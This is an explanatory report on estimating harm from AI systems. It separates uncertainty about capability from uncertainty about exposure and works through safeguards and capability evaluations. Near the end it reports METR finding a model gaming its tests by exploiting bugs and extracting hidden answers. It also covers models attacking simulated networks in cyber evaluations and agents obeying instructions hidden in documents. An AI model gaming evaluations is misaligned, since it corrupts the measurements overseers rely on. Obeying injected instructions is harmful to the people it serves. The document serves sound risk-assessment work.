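# Separating uncertainty about AI capability from uncertainty about exposure in estimates of harm

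## How risk assessment divides harm into hazard, exposure and vulnerability

An estimate of harm from an AI system quantifies the damage the system will probably do over a stated period, such as injuries or dollars lost in a year. It depends on what the system can do to the people it reaches and on how many people it reaches, and an analyst may know little about either. Risk assessment, which produces such estimates for reactors, chemicals and earthquakes, separates the two by dividing harm into hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

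The division matters because two systems can have the same expected harm for different reasons. One hypothetical system controls equipment in chemical laboratories, where 500 people work near it. Each worker has a 2% chance per year of an accident that costs $10 million, so the expected harm is 500 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. Another is a shopping assistant whose maker expects a billion users. Each user has a 1% chance per year of a bad purchase that costs $10, so the expected harm is also $100 million a year.

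Now suppose the laboratory engineers know exactly who the 500 workers are, but can say only that the chance of an accident is between 0.2% and 20%. The harm then lies between $10 million and $1 billion. For the shopping assistant, testers have measured the 1% well, but the product has not launched and anywhere from 200 million to two billion people might adopt it, so the harm lies between $20 million and $200 million. A reader who sees only the two figures of $100 million cannot tell that more testing would narrow the laboratory estimate, while a better forecast of adoption would narrow the estimate for the shopping assistant.

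### The three components

A hazard is a source of potential harm, and analysts describe it by the kind and severity of harm it can cause. Exposure is the people, assets or occasions that the hazard can reach, counted in a stated unit over a stated period. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms those it reaches. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that results from all three. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, point out that risk requires all three, so a hazard that reaches nobody, or only people it cannot hurt, poses no risk.

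This three-part form comes from research on natural disasters. *Disaster risk* (2017), a terminology entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines disaster risk as potential loss over a specific period, determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Capacity means the resources a community has for coping, and most analysts include it in vulnerability. The definition doesn't specify the function. Analysts usually multiply the components, but that choice needs its own justification.

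The standard example is a volcano. The hazard is the eruption, with its lava and pyroclastic flows, and analysts describe it by its frequency, intensity and duration. The exposure is the people, buildings and infrastructure that the eruption would affect. Vulnerability depends on whether a nearby town has shelters, a workable evacuation plan and emergency supplies of food and water. Hazard and exposure can be studied separately, the first by a vulcanologist and the second by a census office that counts the residents.

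Exposure to a volcano depends largely on location. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines exposure in terms of the people, housing and other assets located in hazard-prone areas. Exposure to an AI system depends instead on who has access to it and whom its outputs affect, and these may not be the same people.

### Likelihood, variability and lack of knowledge

A more general account of risk came from the engineering of nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the full set of triplets. They define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities. In their example, the ocean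 is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The two invented systems illustrate the problem. Even if the accident chance were exactly 2% and accidents struck workers independently, the laboratories' yearly loss would have a standard deviation of about $31 million around its mean of $100 million. Under the same assumptions, the shopping assistant's loss would have a standard deviation of about $31,000 around the same mean. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted analysts to report a curve showing the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. Expected value is still an often-used definition of risk, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*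 presents it as one, alongside the more general set of triplets. It is a reasonable summary as long as readers don't assume that risks with the same expected value are equal.

The triplets have no separate place for exposure. The number of people a scenario reaches is included in its damage figure, or in how often the scenario occurs. The framework does treat uncertainty cleanly, starting from two meanings of "probability". If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times, the fraction of heads is a frequency, a measurable fact about the world. Before the tosses, a person can only have a degree of confidence about what that fraction will be. Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word "probability" for this degree of confidence. Their fuller definition of risk replaces the single number pᵢ with a probability curve over the possible frequencies of each scenario.

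Their example of an unplanned turbine shutdown illustrates a distinction that any harm estimate needs. Some power plants have more shutdowns a year than others, and a curve across all plants describes this variability. Variability means real differences between people, uses or occasions, which more knowledge does not remove. An engineer at one plant also faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which evidence can reduce, because the plant has a true shutdown rate that the engineer does not know. The engineer can start with the curve for all plants and update it with the plant's own record of shutdowns. As the record grows, the engineer's curve narrows, but the plants still differ as much as before.

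Estimates of harm from an AI system involve both variability and epistemic uncertainty. Variability comes from differences in what users ask and in how much a bad answer harms them. The uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing exactly how often the system gives bad answers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. They attribute it to scarce historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and a training process whose results even the developers find hard to interpret.

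Researchers disagree about whether probability can express all of this ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick held that when data are insufficient, there is nothing else to use. They proposed an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, with a probability based on none of them having happened yet. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that some uncertainty about AI is severe, in the sense that it can't be given a meaningful number, especially when a system's uses are open-ended. The "other" category works best for systems with a long operating record. For a system a few weeks old, the absence of surprises is weak evidence, so the resulting probability will be close to whatever the analyst assumed at the start.

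### The four steps for chemicals

The clearest precedent for separating what a thing can do from whom it reaches is the regulation of toxic substances. By the early 1980s, critics had challenged US federal decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos. Congress called for a study of how agencies assess such risks, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known to practitioners as the Red Book. Its committee did not recommend radically reorganising the agencies, because it found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix.

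The report divides an assessment into four steps, which *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* summarises. In the first, hazard identification, scientists decide whether a substance can damage people's health at all. In the second, dose–response assessment, they work out how much more common the damage becomes as the dose rises. In the third, exposure assessment, they estimate how much of the substance people come into contact with. Risk characterization combines these results to describe the risk to people, including its uncertainty.

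The second and third steps can be carried out independently. A toxicologist can measure how many animals fall ill at a given dose without knowing how many households drink the contaminated water, and a survey team can count the households without knowing whether the substance is harmful. An error in one result does not affect the other. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, shows how large the uncertainty in the dose–response step can be on its own. If a hundred mice receive a low dose and none falls ill, the experimenter can rule out a high illness rate but cannot tell which of the many possible low rates is the true one. Finding the true rate would take thousands of mice, and data on the households would not help.

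D. Warner North, who sat on the 1983 committee, later played down the four steps. In the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he wrote that the committee's report was mainly about the process of summarising science for decision-makers. The report's first recommendation was to keep risk assessment conceptually distinct from risk management, which weighs the policy options. *Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States* still treats the four steps as the essential ones, though it notes that modern guidance begins earlier, with agreement on which decision the assessment will inform and what it will cover.

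### What "hazard" means from here on

These traditions define "hazard" differently. In cancer research, a hazard is an agent that can cause cancer, however rarely people are exposed to it. Kaplan and Garrick define it as a set of scenarios and consequences, without probabilities. Disaster researchers include likelihood. UNDRR's *Disaster risk assessment* (2017) lists frequency and probability among the characteristics of a hazard, along with location and intensity.

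Writing on AI adds to the confusion, because a "hazard estimate" there often means an estimate of harm that already includes the number of people affected. The opposite mistake, treating a measure of capability as an estimate of harm, is also common. Touzet and colleagues found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk go little further than measuring what models can do. They count capabilities as sources of risk and capability scores as inputs to a risk model. A score on a test of hacking skill is not an estimate of harm, because it doesn't measure damage or count victims.

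Kaplan recalled that a committee of the new Society for Risk Analysis spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. The same advice applies to "hazard", which from here on means the source of potential harm, described by what it can do and how severely. This definition excludes the probability of harm and the number of people exposed. The capability term of an estimate covers the chance of a harmful event per unit of exposure, and the exposure term covers the number of units. Combining both terms with severity gives an estimate of harm.

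### Three AI systems

Zanotti and colleagues applied the division of disaster risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI, using examples in which a different component is the main concern. Their example of high hazard is a system that detects skin cancer. It may outperform a human doctor and still miss a malignant tumour, which can kill the patient. They also class systems that select military targets or inform court decisions as high hazard, because a single error can lead to a death or an unjust imprisonment.

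One poor choice by a recommender system, which selects the videos, products and advertisements that people see online, does little damage by comparison. But these systems influence nearly everyone on the largest platforms, so any effect on privacy, addiction or manipulation is widespread. The companion paper by Zanotti and colleagues mentions the European threshold for a "very large" platform of more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

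Social robots used to care for older adults and teach children illustrate vulnerability. Most of their errors are social, such as misreading an emotion, and the robots usually work in small, controlled settings, so both hazard and exposure are fairly low. The concern is that older adults and children may be more easily harmed by these errors than other people.

The examples are qualitative, and the authors say that all three components always interact. A recommender that exploits its users' weaknesses to sell them things combines high exposure with high vulnerability. Exposure can also extend well beyond the users, as with greenhouse gases from training and running large models. The scheme is good for deciding where to look first, but it does not quantify harm. High hazard alone does not establish high expected harm. A high-hazard diagnostic tool that ten patients use may do less damage in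 a year than a recommender with a hundred million users.

The component that makes a risk large need not be the one that makes it uncertain. A recommender's exposure is enormous, but it is well known because the platform can count users from its own records. The uncertainty is in the effect on each user, which is small. The laboratory system described at the start exposed very few people, and its uncertainty was also in the accident rate.

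### When averages can be multiplied

Dividing harm into components is useful only if an analyst can put them back together, and the usual method is to multiply an average for each. This is correct under a condition that many estimates leave unstated. Let C be the chance of harm per conversation with a chatbot and X the number of conversations a user has in a year. The average harm per user is then

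average(C × X) = average(C) × average(X) + covariance(C, X).

The covariance is positive when C and X tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The average of the product equals the product of the averages only when the covariance is zero, meaning that C and X are uncorrelated.

Suppose half the users have 2 conversations a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and the other half, who are lonelier and less well, have 18 conversations a year, each with a 5 in 10,000 chance. The averages across users are 10 conversations and 3 in 10,000, and multiplying them gives 30 harmful events a year per 10,000 users. The true figure is 46, the average of 2 × 1 and 18 × 5. If the two risks were swapped, so that the heavy users had the lower one, the averages would still give 30, but the true figure would be 14.

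When the data allow it, the analyst can correct the error by averaging the chance of harm over conversations, so that heavy users count for more. In the first case this gives 4.6 in 10,000, and 10 × 4.6 gives the correct figure of 46. With three or more factors, full independence is enough to justify multiplying the averages, but a lack of correlation between each pair is not, because the product of two factors may still correlate with the third.

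Multiplying best guesses for hazard and exposure also requires that the analyst's uncertainties about them be uncorrelated. If whatever would make a system more dangerous than expected would also bring it more users, multiplying the best guesses gives too low an estimate of harm. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for such cases with a joint distribution, a single probability distribution over both frequency and damage.

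### Different evidence and different remedies

The main reason to keep the components apart is that different evidence reduces the uncertainty in each. Tests of a system, trials with users and studies of past failures reduce uncertainty about what the system does when someone encounters it. Sales forecasts, access rules and usage records reduce uncertainty about how often people encounter it. An organisation that does not know which uncertainty is larger may spend its whole budget reducing the smaller one.

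Zanotti and colleagues use cases from outside AI to show that remedies, too, can target hazard, exposure or vulnerability. Several countries removed the hazard of asbestos by banning it. Closing a bridge that shows signs of failure reduces exposure but leaves the hazard in place. Age limits on social networks also reduce exposure, at least in principle, while spam filters and antivirus software make people less vulnerable. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, so a town beneath one has to rely on building restrictions, shelters and evacuation plans.

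Reducing one component of harm does not reduce uncertainty about another. If the laboratories cut the number of workers near their system from 500 to 50, the range of possible harm falls from $10 million to $1 billion down to $1 million to $100 million. The top of the range is still a hundred times the bottom, because the accident rate is as uncertain as before. Limiting exposure would help the maker of the shopping assistant more, because its uncertainty is about the number of users. If it capped enrolment at 200 million, the expected harm would be at most about $20 million a year, and it would no longer need to know how many people want the product.

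## Writing the estimate so that each factor has one meaning

An analyst can report uncertainty about capability separately from uncertainty about exposure only if each quantity in the estimate appears in just one term. Many quantities could go in either the capability term or the exposure term. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests makes a system less able to do harm and also reduces the number of dangerous requests that reach the model. The analyst has to settle such cases before entering any numbers, because nobody can tell from the total whether the filter was counted once, twice or not at all.

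### Six choices before the numbers

Take a hypothetical online shop whose AI agent answers customers and can pay refunds. All of its figures are invented. Before estimating anything, the analyst makes six choices in this order:

1. The harm and its unit. The shop counts dollars paid out in refunds that its policy does not allow.
2. The pathway, which is one described chain of events from the system to the harm. A customer asks for a refund in good faith, the agent misreads the policy and orders a payment, nothing stops it, and the money leaves the shop's account.
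3. The configured system, which is a model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. The shop uses one version of a model with one set of instructions. It can order refunds of up to $200, and a clerk reviews any above $50.
4. The exposure unit, which is what counts as one opportunity for harm. Here it is one conversation.
5. The period, which is one year.
6. The baseline without AI. Human staff would handle the same conversations and would also pay some refunds by mistake.

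The third choice matters because the same model can be harmless in one product and costly in another. A model that can only answer questions never pays a refund, however often it misreads the policy. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, therefore evaluates the configured system. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) likewise holds that risk does not belong to a model in isolation and can change with deployment conditions. If the shop raised the refund limit to $1,000, the old estimate would no longer apply to its agent.

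The boundary can be hard to draw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies build general-purpose models into products with parts from several vendors, and that there is no standard way to list what such a product depends on. An analyst can at least record which version of each part the tests covered.

Developers also use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model causes slightly more harm than the last, every comparison with a predecessor looks reassuring while the total harm rises. Comparing each model with a baseline without AI avoids this problem.

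The analyst should calculate the total harm with AI and the total harm without it, then subtract. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts a year without AI, of which 2% succeed, and 150 with AI, of which 4% succeed. Successful frauds rise from 2 to 6, so AI adds 4. Multiplying the two increases, 50 attempts and 2 percentage points, gives only 1.

### The expected loss from one conversation

Srivastava, an independent researcher, writes the expected loss from one exposure as a product of three factors. Let A be the configured system. F is the event that a failure of the stated kind occurs in one conversation, H is the event that the failure causes the stated harm despite the safeguards, and S is the size of that harm. The loss L equals S when F and H both occur, and zero otherwise. Its average is therefore the chance that both occur, multiplied by the average of S in the cases where they do:

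E[L | A] = P(F and H | A) × E[S | F, H, A].

The bar means "given". The chance that both events occur is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so P(F and H | A) = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A). Substituting this gives the identity:

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | F, H, A].

Suppose the shop's agent orders an undue refund in 1% of conversations, 80% of those refunds go through, and the ones that go through average $30. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.8 × $30, or $0.24 per conversation. Over 500,000 conversations a year, it is $120,000. Multiplying by the number of conversations does not require them to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If human staff would have lost $0.10 per conversation, or $50,000 a year, the agent adds $70,000 to the annual loss.

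The number of conversations is the exposure term. The first two factors together form the capability term, which here is a 0.8% chance of a harmful payment per conversation. The last factor is severity, which includes the effect of vulnerability. The analyst should define the harmful event as the moment the hazard reaches a person or asset, to keep vulnerability out of the capability term. For a medical-advice assistant, that could be when a patient takes the wrong dose, and how ill the patient then becomes would count as severity.

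The identity follows from the rules of probability, but the rest of Srivastava's method needs experimental confirmation, and the November 2026 preprint states that nobody has validated that part. The identity does not help estimate its factors, and it works only when severity has a numerical scale, such as dollars or hours of outage. For harms that people can only rank, such as damage to a reputation, Srivastava replaces the last factor with the chance that the harm reaches a stated level.

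### Why each factor depends on the ones before it

The $30 in the shop's estimate is the average size of the undue refunds that go through. Suppose three-quarters of the undue refunds the agent orders are for $20 and the rest are for $180. The clerk reviews only the large ones and stops four out of five of them. All of the small refunds and a fifth of the large ones go through, which is 80% of the number ordered. The average undue refund ordered is $60, but the average that goes through is $30. An analyst who used $60 would double the expected loss by counting payments that the clerk had stopped.

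Safeguards can also raise the average severity of harm. In a hypothetical comparison by Srivastava, an automatic limit check cuts the chance that a failure causes harm from 80% to 1%, but average severity rises from 60 to 70 currency units because the remaining harms are the larger ones.

The test for the middle factor has to use mistakes like the agent's own, because a clerk who catches nearly all of the obvious mistakes in a training exercise may miss the plausible ones that the agent makes.

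The first factor depends on how the system is configured. In an earlier version of the formula, Vishal Srivastava and Tanmay Sah assumed that the chance of failure does not depend on how much the organisation automates. That assumption is hard to defend for agents. An agent that reads customers' documents and controls a payment tool can fail in ways that a simple chatbot cannot, for example by obeying an instruction hidden in a document.

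### Harm without a failure

A fraudster tells the shop's agent that a parcel never arrived. The agent follows the policy correctly and pays. There was no failure, so the identity gives this conversation an expected loss of zero, but the shop has lost money.

Srivastava treats misuse as a separate pathway, where the expected loss is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that an attempt succeeds against the safeguards, times the average loss from a success. It is often simpler to use the attempt as the unit of exposure, so that the number of attempts is the exposure term and the success rate is the capability term. If the analyst keeps the conversation as the unit, the loss per conversation should include the chance of an attempt, and multiplying by the number of attempts as well would count them twice.

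Harm can also come from a system that does what its owner intended. If the shop's policy wrongly denies refunds to customers whose parcels were stolen, the agent will apply it and those customers will lose money. Tests of whether the agent follows the policy cannot find this problem, because every answer passes. The expected loss on this pathway is the chance of the harmful behaviour times its average severity, with no failure factor.

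In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish incompetence-based hazards, where a system fails at something people want, from competence-based hazards, where it succeeds at something they don't want. They argue that measures such as accuracy readily capture the failures, while harmful successes are harder to assess and will probably do more damage. The prediction about damage is their judgement and is not based on measured losses.

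The analyst can add the expected losses from separate pathways as long as no loss is counted in two of them. For example, a customer's lie and the agent's misreading may both contribute to the same bad refund, and adding the two pathways would then count that refund twice. If the overlap is unknown, the combined expected loss still lies between the larger of the two expected losses and their sum.

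### Two other ways to divide the estimate

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) expresses risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, a form common in national security. Threat covers the actors who might cause harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence means the resulting harm.

Consequence corresponds to severity, but vulnerability means something different here than in disaster research. It describes an attacker's way in, such as an unpatched server, so it belongs with the chance that an attempt succeeds. Threat is the larger difficulty because it combines how many people might attack with how much an AI system helps each of them. If an analyst rates a threat as "high, but uncertain", the reader cannot tell whether the doubt is about how many attackers there are or how capable they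 are.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that the formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation, partly because its factors are not independent. For example, attackers adapt and weaknesses shift in response to defences. Conditional factors solve part of this problem. Srivastava's identity holds even when failure, harm and severity are related, because each factor describes only the cases in which the earlier events occurred. But the identity describes one configured system facing one population of users. If a stronger filter makes some attackers give up and others try harder, the analyst needs new estimates of both how often attacks are attempted and how often they succeed.

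Wisakanto and colleagues adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (the access and surroundings that let it act) could harm individuals, society or the biosphere. The assessor gives each scenario a likelihood and a severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data rarely support anything finer.

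The method is most useful for the second of the six choices, finding the pathways. In its bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one feature, such as skill at planning or access to a particular tool, and asks what harms become possible if that feature reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed. The method is less suited to separating capability from exposure. A scenario may be likely because the system often fails or because many people use it, and a single likelihood does not distinguish the two. To separate them, the assessor has to record the assumed number of occasions next to each band. The categories also overlap on purpose so that fewer hazards are missed, but the assessor should remove the overlaps before adding up losses.

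### Where common quantities belong

The following convention gives each factor one meaning in most cases. Exposure is the number of occasions, counted before any safeguard acts on them. Capability covers what happens on each occasion until the hazard reaches someone, and vulnerability covers what happens after that.

| Quantity | Where it belongs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attempted misuse | Capability term | Measure it with the safeguards running |
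| Propensity | Capability term | Leave it out if the failure rate comes from ordinary use |
| Number of users | Exposure term | Multiply by conversations per user if the unit is a conversation |
| Number of attackers | Exposure term of the misuse pathway | Multiply by attempts per attacker |
| Rules on who may have an account | Exposure term | Count only the people they admit |
| Tool permissions | Capability term | A cap on the size of a payment affects severity instead |
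| Content filter | Capability term | Count requests before the filter acts |
| Human review before an action | Capability term | Credit only the errors that reviewers stop |
| Recovery of losses afterwards | Vulnerability | Subtract only what the victims get back |

Some models of cyberattacks use four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage. The first two are both part of exposure.

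Propensity, how often a system does a harmful thing it is able to do, is easy to count twice. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 40% of trials when testers try hard to elicit it, but in only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The 0.1% already reflects both what the model can do and how often it does it, so multiplying it by a separate propensity would make the model look safer than it is.

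### Counting a safeguard once

The table puts content filters in the capability term, but putting them in the exposure term can also give a correct answer. Suppose people make 1,000 requests a year for help with fraud, a filter blocks 90% of them, and 20% would succeed without the filter. Then 100 requests get through, and 20 of those succeed if the blocked requests would have had the same success rate as the rest. The analyst can write this as 1,000 requests × 2%, with the filter in the capability term, or as 100 unblocked requests × 20%, with the filter in the exposure term.

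If one team counts 100 unblocked requests and another measures a 2% success rate with the filter on, multiplying their numbers gives 2 successful frauds, a tenth of the true figure. The mistake is hard to spot because both teams reported correct numbers.

Counting the filter in the capability term is more practical because the filter probably misses the best-disguised requests, and these may come from the people most able to use the answers. If half of the 100 unblocked requests succeed, there are 50 frauds, but applying the 20% success rate measured without the filter would give only 20. Testers who measure success across all attempts, with the filter running, get the correct rate of 5% without studying the unblocked requests separately.

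Some safeguards have two effects. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio vaccination, which sharply reduced both people's vulnerability and the threat from the virus. A filter might similarly block some people's requests and discourage other people from trying. The analyst can credit both effects, but each needs its own evidence. A test can measure the share of requests that the filter blocks, while measuring deterrence requires comparing how many people try with and without the filter.

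To estimate how many harmful requests get past two safeguards, an analyst needs to know whether the safeguards tend to miss the same requests. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a human reviewer misses 20%, multiplying gives 2% that get past both, which is correct only if their misses are independent. If the reviewer misses everything that the filter misses, the figure is 10%. Srivastava recommends using the full range, here from 0 to 10%, unless there is evidence of independence. An analyst who needs a safe upper limit should then use 10%, as if there were no reviewer.

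Srivastava also proposes running the same failures with a safeguard on and off. In a hypothetical test, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, which suggests that the safeguard prevents 96% of the harm. Because the samples are small, Srivastava compares the highest plausible rate of harm with the safeguard to the lowest plausible rate without it, and credits the safeguard with preventing only 59%.

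An analyst can also count the same uncertainty twice. Srivastava imagines a system that loses between 1,000 and 12,000 currency units over 100,000 sessions, and a monitoring programme that prevents between 25.2% and 57.6% of the loss. The programme therefore saves between 252 and 6,912 units. If an analyst instead subtracted the range of losses with monitoring (424 to 8,976) from the range without it, the saving would appear to lie between −7,976 and 11,576. The negative values come from pairing a low failure rate without monitoring with a high failure rate under monitoring, although the example assumes that monitoring does not change the failure rate.

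### Users or conversations

Changing the exposure unit does not change the expected harm, but it can move uncertainty from one term to the other. Suppose the shop has exactly 100,000 customers and has measured its agent's failures well, but does not know how often customers will contact the agent. Its best guess is 5 conversations per customer per year, but the true number could be as low as 2 or as high as 10.

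| Exposure unit | Exposure term | Capability term | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 200,000 to 1,000,000 conversations | 0.008 harmful payments per conversation | $48,000 to $240,000 |
| Customer | 100,000 customers | 0.016 to 0.08 harmful payments per customer | $48,000 to $240,000 |

Changing the unit from conversations to customers moves all of the uncertainty from the exposure term to the capability term, because the harm per customer includes how often each customer uses the agent. More tests of the agent still would not narrow the range, because the shop doesn't know how often customers will write in.

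For most pathways, the best unit is one that can be reproduced in testing and counted in usage records. Each test of the shop's agent is one conversation, and the shop can count conversations in its logs. Older industries use units suited to their own machines. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit on catastrophic failures per flight-hour and UK nuclear limits on the risk of death per plant-year. An aircraft may fly a few hundred or a few thousand hours a year, so with a limit per aircraft, the failure rate would depend partly on how much each aircraft flew.

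A conversation can have the same problem. If an update leads the shop's agent to make 30 tool calls in a typical conversation instead of 3, failures per conversation may rise even though each call is as reliable as before. The analyst could make the tool call the unit, or keep the conversation as the unit and repeat the tests. But for some harms, a smaller unit would be a mistake. If a companion chatbot makes a person dependent on it over several months, no single conversation causes the harm, and the natural unit is one person using the chatbot for a year.

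## Estimating what the system can do with exposure held fixed

The capability term is the chance of harm per occasion, so it should be the same whether a system has a thousand users or a billion. To estimate it, an analyst describes one occasion in full, then finds out how often such an occasion would end in harm.

### Describing one occasion

An estimate of what a system can do usually depends most on five conditions: the user, the tools, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the target. Suppose an analyst estimates that an AI agent can steal data from a company 30% of the time. The figure means little until the analyst specifies, for example, that an experienced criminal directs the agent, that it has standard hacking software and $200 of computing time, that the developer's filters are off, that it gets one attempt, and that the target is a small firm with no security staff. Changing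 any of these conditions could change the 30%, but changing the number of criminals would not.

Estimates of capability can easily leave out the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The 30% applies when exposure is counted in attempts, and the 83% when it is counted in campaigns of five attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a company that notices one attack may block the next, and an attacker may learn from a failure.

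An analyst can hold conditions fixed and still cover several kinds of target by estimating a success rate for each. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of tests against undefended networks and 5% of tests against defended ones. If a quarter of attempts target undefended networks, the average success rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 24%. The success rates come from testing the agent, while the one-quarter share comes from evidence about which networks attackers choose.

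### Best performance and usual behaviour

The pathway determines which behaviour the analyst should measure. A person who wants to misuse a system will rephrase requests, retry and pay for more computing time, so an estimate of misuse should be based on the best performance that attackers in that pathway could get from the system with the effort and money available to them. An estimate of accidents should be based on the system's usual behaviour, because most people harmed by accident were not trying to get a harmful result.

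To measure a system's best performance, testers instruct it to do the harmful thing and help it as much as they can. To measure its usual behaviour, they give it ordinary tasks and count how often the harmful thing happens unprompted. The best performance is at most an upper limit on the usual behaviour. A test of a few hundred ordinary conversations may also miss rare failures that would appear in millions.

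### Ten attempts at a simulated network

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a measurement of a model's best performance at cyberattacks. Its testers directed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

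Three completions in ten attempts are consistent with a wide range of success rates. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65%. At a rate of 7%, three or more completions would happen 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Across this interval, the chance of at least one success in a campaign of five independent attempts ranges from 29% to more than 99%.

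AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps most of the earlier one. If the two versions were equally able and completed nine of the twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time, so these runs alone are weak evidence that the newer version is better. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that network before.

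AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved a harder network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, at 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

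Sampling error is often the cheapest uncertainty to reduce. About 100 runs would narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $17,000. The extra runs would make the estimate more precise for that network only, so measuring how success varies between companies would require more networks.

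### Three results from one set of runs

The score can also depend on what the testers count as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

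METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and no single interval shows this. METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

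How a harm estimate should treat a run in which the model cheated depends on whether the same trick would work outside the test. Finding a file that contains the expected answer doesn't show that the model could carry out a theft, because a real target has no such file, but it also doesn't show that the model would have failed without the file. Such a run is closest to missing data. However, when METR discarded the cheating runs, it had none left for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it is better to fix the bug and run the task again. Some cheating would also work outside the test. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, a skill that someone attacking a real system might want.

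The cheating is also evidence about usual behaviour, since it was not part of the tasks. METR believes the cheating rate depends partly on the wording of the instructions, so an analyst who uses the rate as a measure of propensity should record the prompts with it.

Results on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, also depend on how attempts are scored. In its first ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) but finished the attack only three times (30%). If the harm is the takeover of a network, the 30% completion rate is the relevant figure. The average number of steps is useful for comparing models that never finish, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16.

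### Weak effort and models that recognise tests

A test of best performance gives too low a result when the testers do not draw out the model's full ability. Researchers call this work elicitation. It includes writing good instructions, supplying tools and allowing enough tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

When AISI measured cyber time horizons, it set a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI acknowledges that it underestimates what the models can do because of the limit and its simple agent software. The horizons are suitable for tracking a trend, but an analyst estimating harm should use a token budget that an attacker would have.

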